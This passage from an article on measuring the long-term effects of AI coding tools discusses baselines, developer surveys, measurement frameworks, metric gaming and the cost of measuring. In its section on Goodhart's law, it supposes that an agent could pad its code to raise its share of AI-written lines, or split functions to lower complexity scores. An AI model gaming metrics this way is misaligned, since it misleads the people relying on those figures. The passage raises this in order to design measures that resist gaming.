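| 12 months | Failures and successful features compared with the same season, traced defects from the first half-year, cost over a year | Maintenance of the first year's code |
| 24 months | Defects and repairs in the first year's code, changes in who can repair it, trend in cost | Costs that build up over several years |

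The three-month reading is mainly for catching serious problems, such as a review queue that keeps growing. In the Cursor projects, speed and complexity had already begun to diverge by then. Failure figures lag because each deployment needs 90 days of follow-up, so the six-month reading covers only deployments from the first three months.

In Google's sample calculation, an AI tool recovers its costs in eight months, and Google describes 12 to 18 months as acceptable for large companies. A company that stops measuring once the tool has paid for itself would miss later repairs. Shore models a project that adopts AI after three years. If the tool doubles both the team's output and its maintenance costs, the gain is gone after five months, and the team is permanently slower than it would have been without AI.

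In another of Shore's charts, the simulated cost of a day's useful work falls from $1,678 to $1,059 at adoption and returns to the level without AI within nine months. It stays within $100 of that level until almost two years after adoption, and at three years it is $574 above it. Agents that also do the maintenance could change these figures completely. But if a real project followed this course, the readings at 12 and 24 months would show little difference in cost, so the automatic records should keep running after the study's last reading to capture any later rise.

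### Rebuilding a lost baseline

Most companies adopted AI tools without recording anything beforehand, but their systems did. He and colleagues used old pull request records to establish what developers had produced before the order to double output. A company can do the same in five steps:

1. Export the old pull requests, with their sizes and review times, from the code-hosting site. Do this early, because some systems delete build and deployment logs after a few months.
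2. Match deployments to commits to calculate lead time and deployment frequency.
3. Check out the code as it stood at the end of each past quarter and run today's version of the static analysis program on it, with today's rules. Stored results from an older version are not comparable.
4. Classify the old incidents under the new counting rules, mixed with recent ones so that the people doing it don't know which period each comes from.
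5. Trace defects only for changes made at least six months before adoption, so that their whole follow-up period lies before it too.

Old incident logs are the weakest part of the historical data, because a team that logged only serious failures in 2024 will seem less reliable once it starts logging every failure. Comparing only severe incidents reduces the error.

A company can't run a survey or a repair drill retroactively, because people can't return to what they knew two years ago. But it still has the old code, so it can ask newcomers to make the same standard change, half of them in the version from before it adopted AI tools and half in the current one. Because they all work in the same month with the same tools, a difference in their times reflects the code, although newer versions also contain more features.

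An earlier baseline period contains less AI-assisted code, but it also differs from the present in more ways unrelated to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* uses the first quarter of 2024, when none of its detection methods found AI use in any pull request. Even that quarter probably included some AI use, because code from autocomplete leaves few traces.

### What developers consider important

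In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,989 responses to a survey that the bank BNY Mellon gave its engineers about GitHub Copilot. Three of the five researchers work for the bank. About 86% of respondents were satisfied or very satisfied with the tool, but around 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week.

Developers' satisfaction with Copilot and the time they said it saved them were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.34, so one accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied but reported saving no more than half an hour a week, while over 100 reported saving at least two hours and were neutral or dissatisfied. A company might have judged Copilot a success or cancelled it depending on whether it asked only about satisfaction or only about time.

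To find out what else mattered, the researchers interviewed 11 employees, including three managers, and grouped their answers into six factors:

| Factor | Example from the interviews | In DORA or SPACE? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficiency | Solving a problem without asking colleagues or searching the web | Neither |
| Frustration and mental effort | Asking the same question four or five times to get a correct answer | SPACE |
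| Rate and quality of task completion | Finishing a five-day task in three | DORA |
| Ease of peer review | Colleagues having to repair a junior's misguided optimisation | SPACE |
| Technical expertise | Juniors accepting code because it works | Neither |
| Ownership of the work | Knowing where to look when code you wrote fails | Neither |

(SPACE is a framework for measuring developers' work, described below.) Chen and colleagues emphasise the last two factors, long-term ones that earlier studies of AI tools had largely ignored. The repair drill covers both reasonably well, because it tests whether people know the code well enough to find a fault in it.

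The interviewees also found Copilot useful for writing tests and documentation, where one had cut a day's task to an hour, but poor at improving existing code. A study should therefore report request-to-release time separately for new features and for changes to old code, or a shift towards easier work will look like a speedup from the tool.

The study collected opinions at one company about one tool, before the bank's developers worked with agents. The researchers did not ask anyone to rank the factors, so nobody knows whether most developers would put expertise above speed. They also classify the time savings as an objective measure, although engineers estimated them, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. The fourteen measures do not include self-sufficiency or frustration. Two survey questions at each reading would cover them, and a third on exhaustion would be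 worth adding, since one manager told Shore that every team was reporting burnout.

### What the existing frameworks add

A company can take its measures from several existing frameworks. Much of the advice on choosing a framework comes from firms that sell measurement.

**SPACE** stands for satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency. Researchers at GitHub, Microsoft and the University of Victoria published it in 2021. Red Hat's *How to approach DevOps metrics* treats it as a complement to the DORA metrics, which focus on releasing working software. SPACE lists areas to consider, and each company chooses its own formulas. In a study of AI tools, it is mainly useful as a reminder to ask about collaboration and satisfaction.

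**DX Core 4** combines DORA, SPACE and DevEx, a framework that looks at productivity from the developer's point of view. It comes from DX, some of whose staff helped write the earlier frameworks, and has four dimensions that are meant to counterbalance one another. *Measuring Engineering Team Performance* lists their main measures as pull requests per engineer for speed, DX's own survey index for effectiveness, change failure rate for quality, and the share of time spent on new features for business impact.

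Core 4's measure of time spent on new features is a useful addition, because that time falls as maintenance grows. Its speed measure is a poor choice for studying AI, since agents can produce any number of pull requests. DX reports that more than 300 companies have used Core 4, with gains in engineering efficiency of 3% to 12%, but these results come from its own customers.

**DX's AI Measurement Framework** covers utilisation, impact and cost. Reock calls it "vendor-agnostic", which is fair for AI tools, but DX sells the platform that collects the figures and recommends using the framework with Core 4. The framework adds cost, which DORA's five metrics leave out, and usage, which helps to explain results. If a tool had no effect, for example, the company needs to know whether people used it.

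DORA's guide *Choosing measurement frameworks to fit your organizational goals* (D'Angelo, Murillo and colleagues, 2025) advises companies to start by identifying the decision the figures will inform. It suggests combining the DORA metrics with HEART, a Google framework for measuring users' experience of a product, in this case developers' experience of the AI tool. It also advises companies to keep their existing measures when they adopt AI, because those provide the baseline.

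D'Angelo and colleagues warn that automatic records aren't objective either, since teams set up their tools differently and people have to interpret the results. They ultimately consider a framework right if it spurs an organisation to act. That standard may be enough for a team that wants to improve, but a study also needs measures that can show when its sponsors are wrong.

Any of these frameworks can supply measures for a long study, but none specifies when to take them or how long to follow a piece of code, so the company has to set the timetable.

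### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target, because they find ways to raise the number without improving what it was supposed to represent. AI tools make this easier because they can produce very large amounts of almost any output a company counts.

One company ordered a doubling of pull requests and got it, but people reviewed a smaller share of them. Shore considers pull request counts arbitrary even without a quota, because a pull request can change ten lines or ten thousand.

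Token rankings led to more obvious gaming. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb an internal ranking. Amazon had told them that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several feared that managers were watching anyway. At Meta, an employee built a ranking of about 85,000 colleagues, who together used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. That figure does not measure what they delivered. Meta's technology chief defended heavy use, saying that one engineer who spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens was five to ten times as productive.

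Amazon closed its ranking on 29 May 2026 and replaced it with "normalized deployments", which count AI-assisted code that ships, according to the Miami Herald. In October it told engineers that using more tokens does not mean delivering more value, Tom's Hardware reported in *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. The new measure is better because trivial prompts don't raise it, but a team could still raise it by splitting its work into more deployments.

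**The share of AI-written code** has the same weakness. Suppose people write 10,000 lines a month and an agent writes another 10,000, so the agent's share is 50%. If the agent starts using three lines where one would do, its share rises to 75%, but users get the same features.

Gothelf, in *The Amazon AI Tokens Problem Isn’t an Amazon Problem*, sees a warning sign when a company has targets for AI use but none for results. Harvey recommends choosing several metrics with "a healthy amount of tension between them". A pair of measures helps if gaming one makes the other worse. For example, token padding immediately raises the cost per successful feature, and skipping reviews shortens the review wait but raises the share of unreviewed changes. Similarly, an agent can lower complexity scores by splitting long functions, but that won't help anyone pass the repair drill.

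Deployment frequency and change failure rate, the best-known pair of measures, can overstate improvement because smaller deployments improve both even if users encounter just as many faults. Smaller deployments alone don't improve the number of failures at each severity or the number of successful features.

Pairs can fail too. A team that sets its own feature goals may set easy ones, so someone outside the team should approve those goals before release. Shore advises companies to measure ways of working rather than teams or individuals, and to stop measuring once they have learned what they wanted to know. A two-year study can't stop early, but it can follow the rest of the advice. The company can collect the figures automatically, tell everyone what it collects, and keep the results out of pay decisions, targets and rankings.

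### Are fourteen measures too many?

Harvey's doubts about elaborate data collection apply here. Recording many measures takes time and makes it more likely that one will look good by chance, and managers may pick that one. To prevent this, the company can choose two or three measures in advance to base its decision on, such as successful features, failures by severity and cost, and use the others only to explain the result.

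The effort of measuring depends on the company's size. Suppose a company with 200 developers and 20 services spends 320 hours connecting its records. Classifying 12 failures per service per quarter, at half an hour each, takes 480 hours a year. Drills twice a year take about 200 hours, including preparation. The total, 1,000 hours, is half a developer's working year, or about $88,000 at Google's figure for pay. At $856 per developer per month, the same company would spend about $2 million a year on AI fees. Measuring would add about 4% to that, a small expense for evidence on whether to keep paying for the tools.

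For a team of six, the 320 hours of set-up alone would cost about $28,000, nearly half of its yearly AI fees of $62,000. The team would also learn less, because it makes too few deployments to detect small changes. Staron, in *The Synthetic Engineer*, a professor of software engineering, recommends picking a few metrics and sticking to them, and prefers automatic records to surveys. A small team can manage with four:

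- the request and release dates of each feature, with a note of whether it met its goal;
- the number of failures that users noticed, with their severity and length;
- the monthly AI bill;
- a repair drill twice a year, on code that the person being tested did not write or prompt.

The first three fit in a spreadsheet and take a few minutes a week. DORA's short online questionnaire, answered at each reading, can add rough values for the delivery metrics. From these records, a team could see a rise from 5 failures a quarter to 12 within a year, or a bill that grows while the number of successful features doesn't. It could not see a 10% gain in speed, and would have to rely on larger studies for that.
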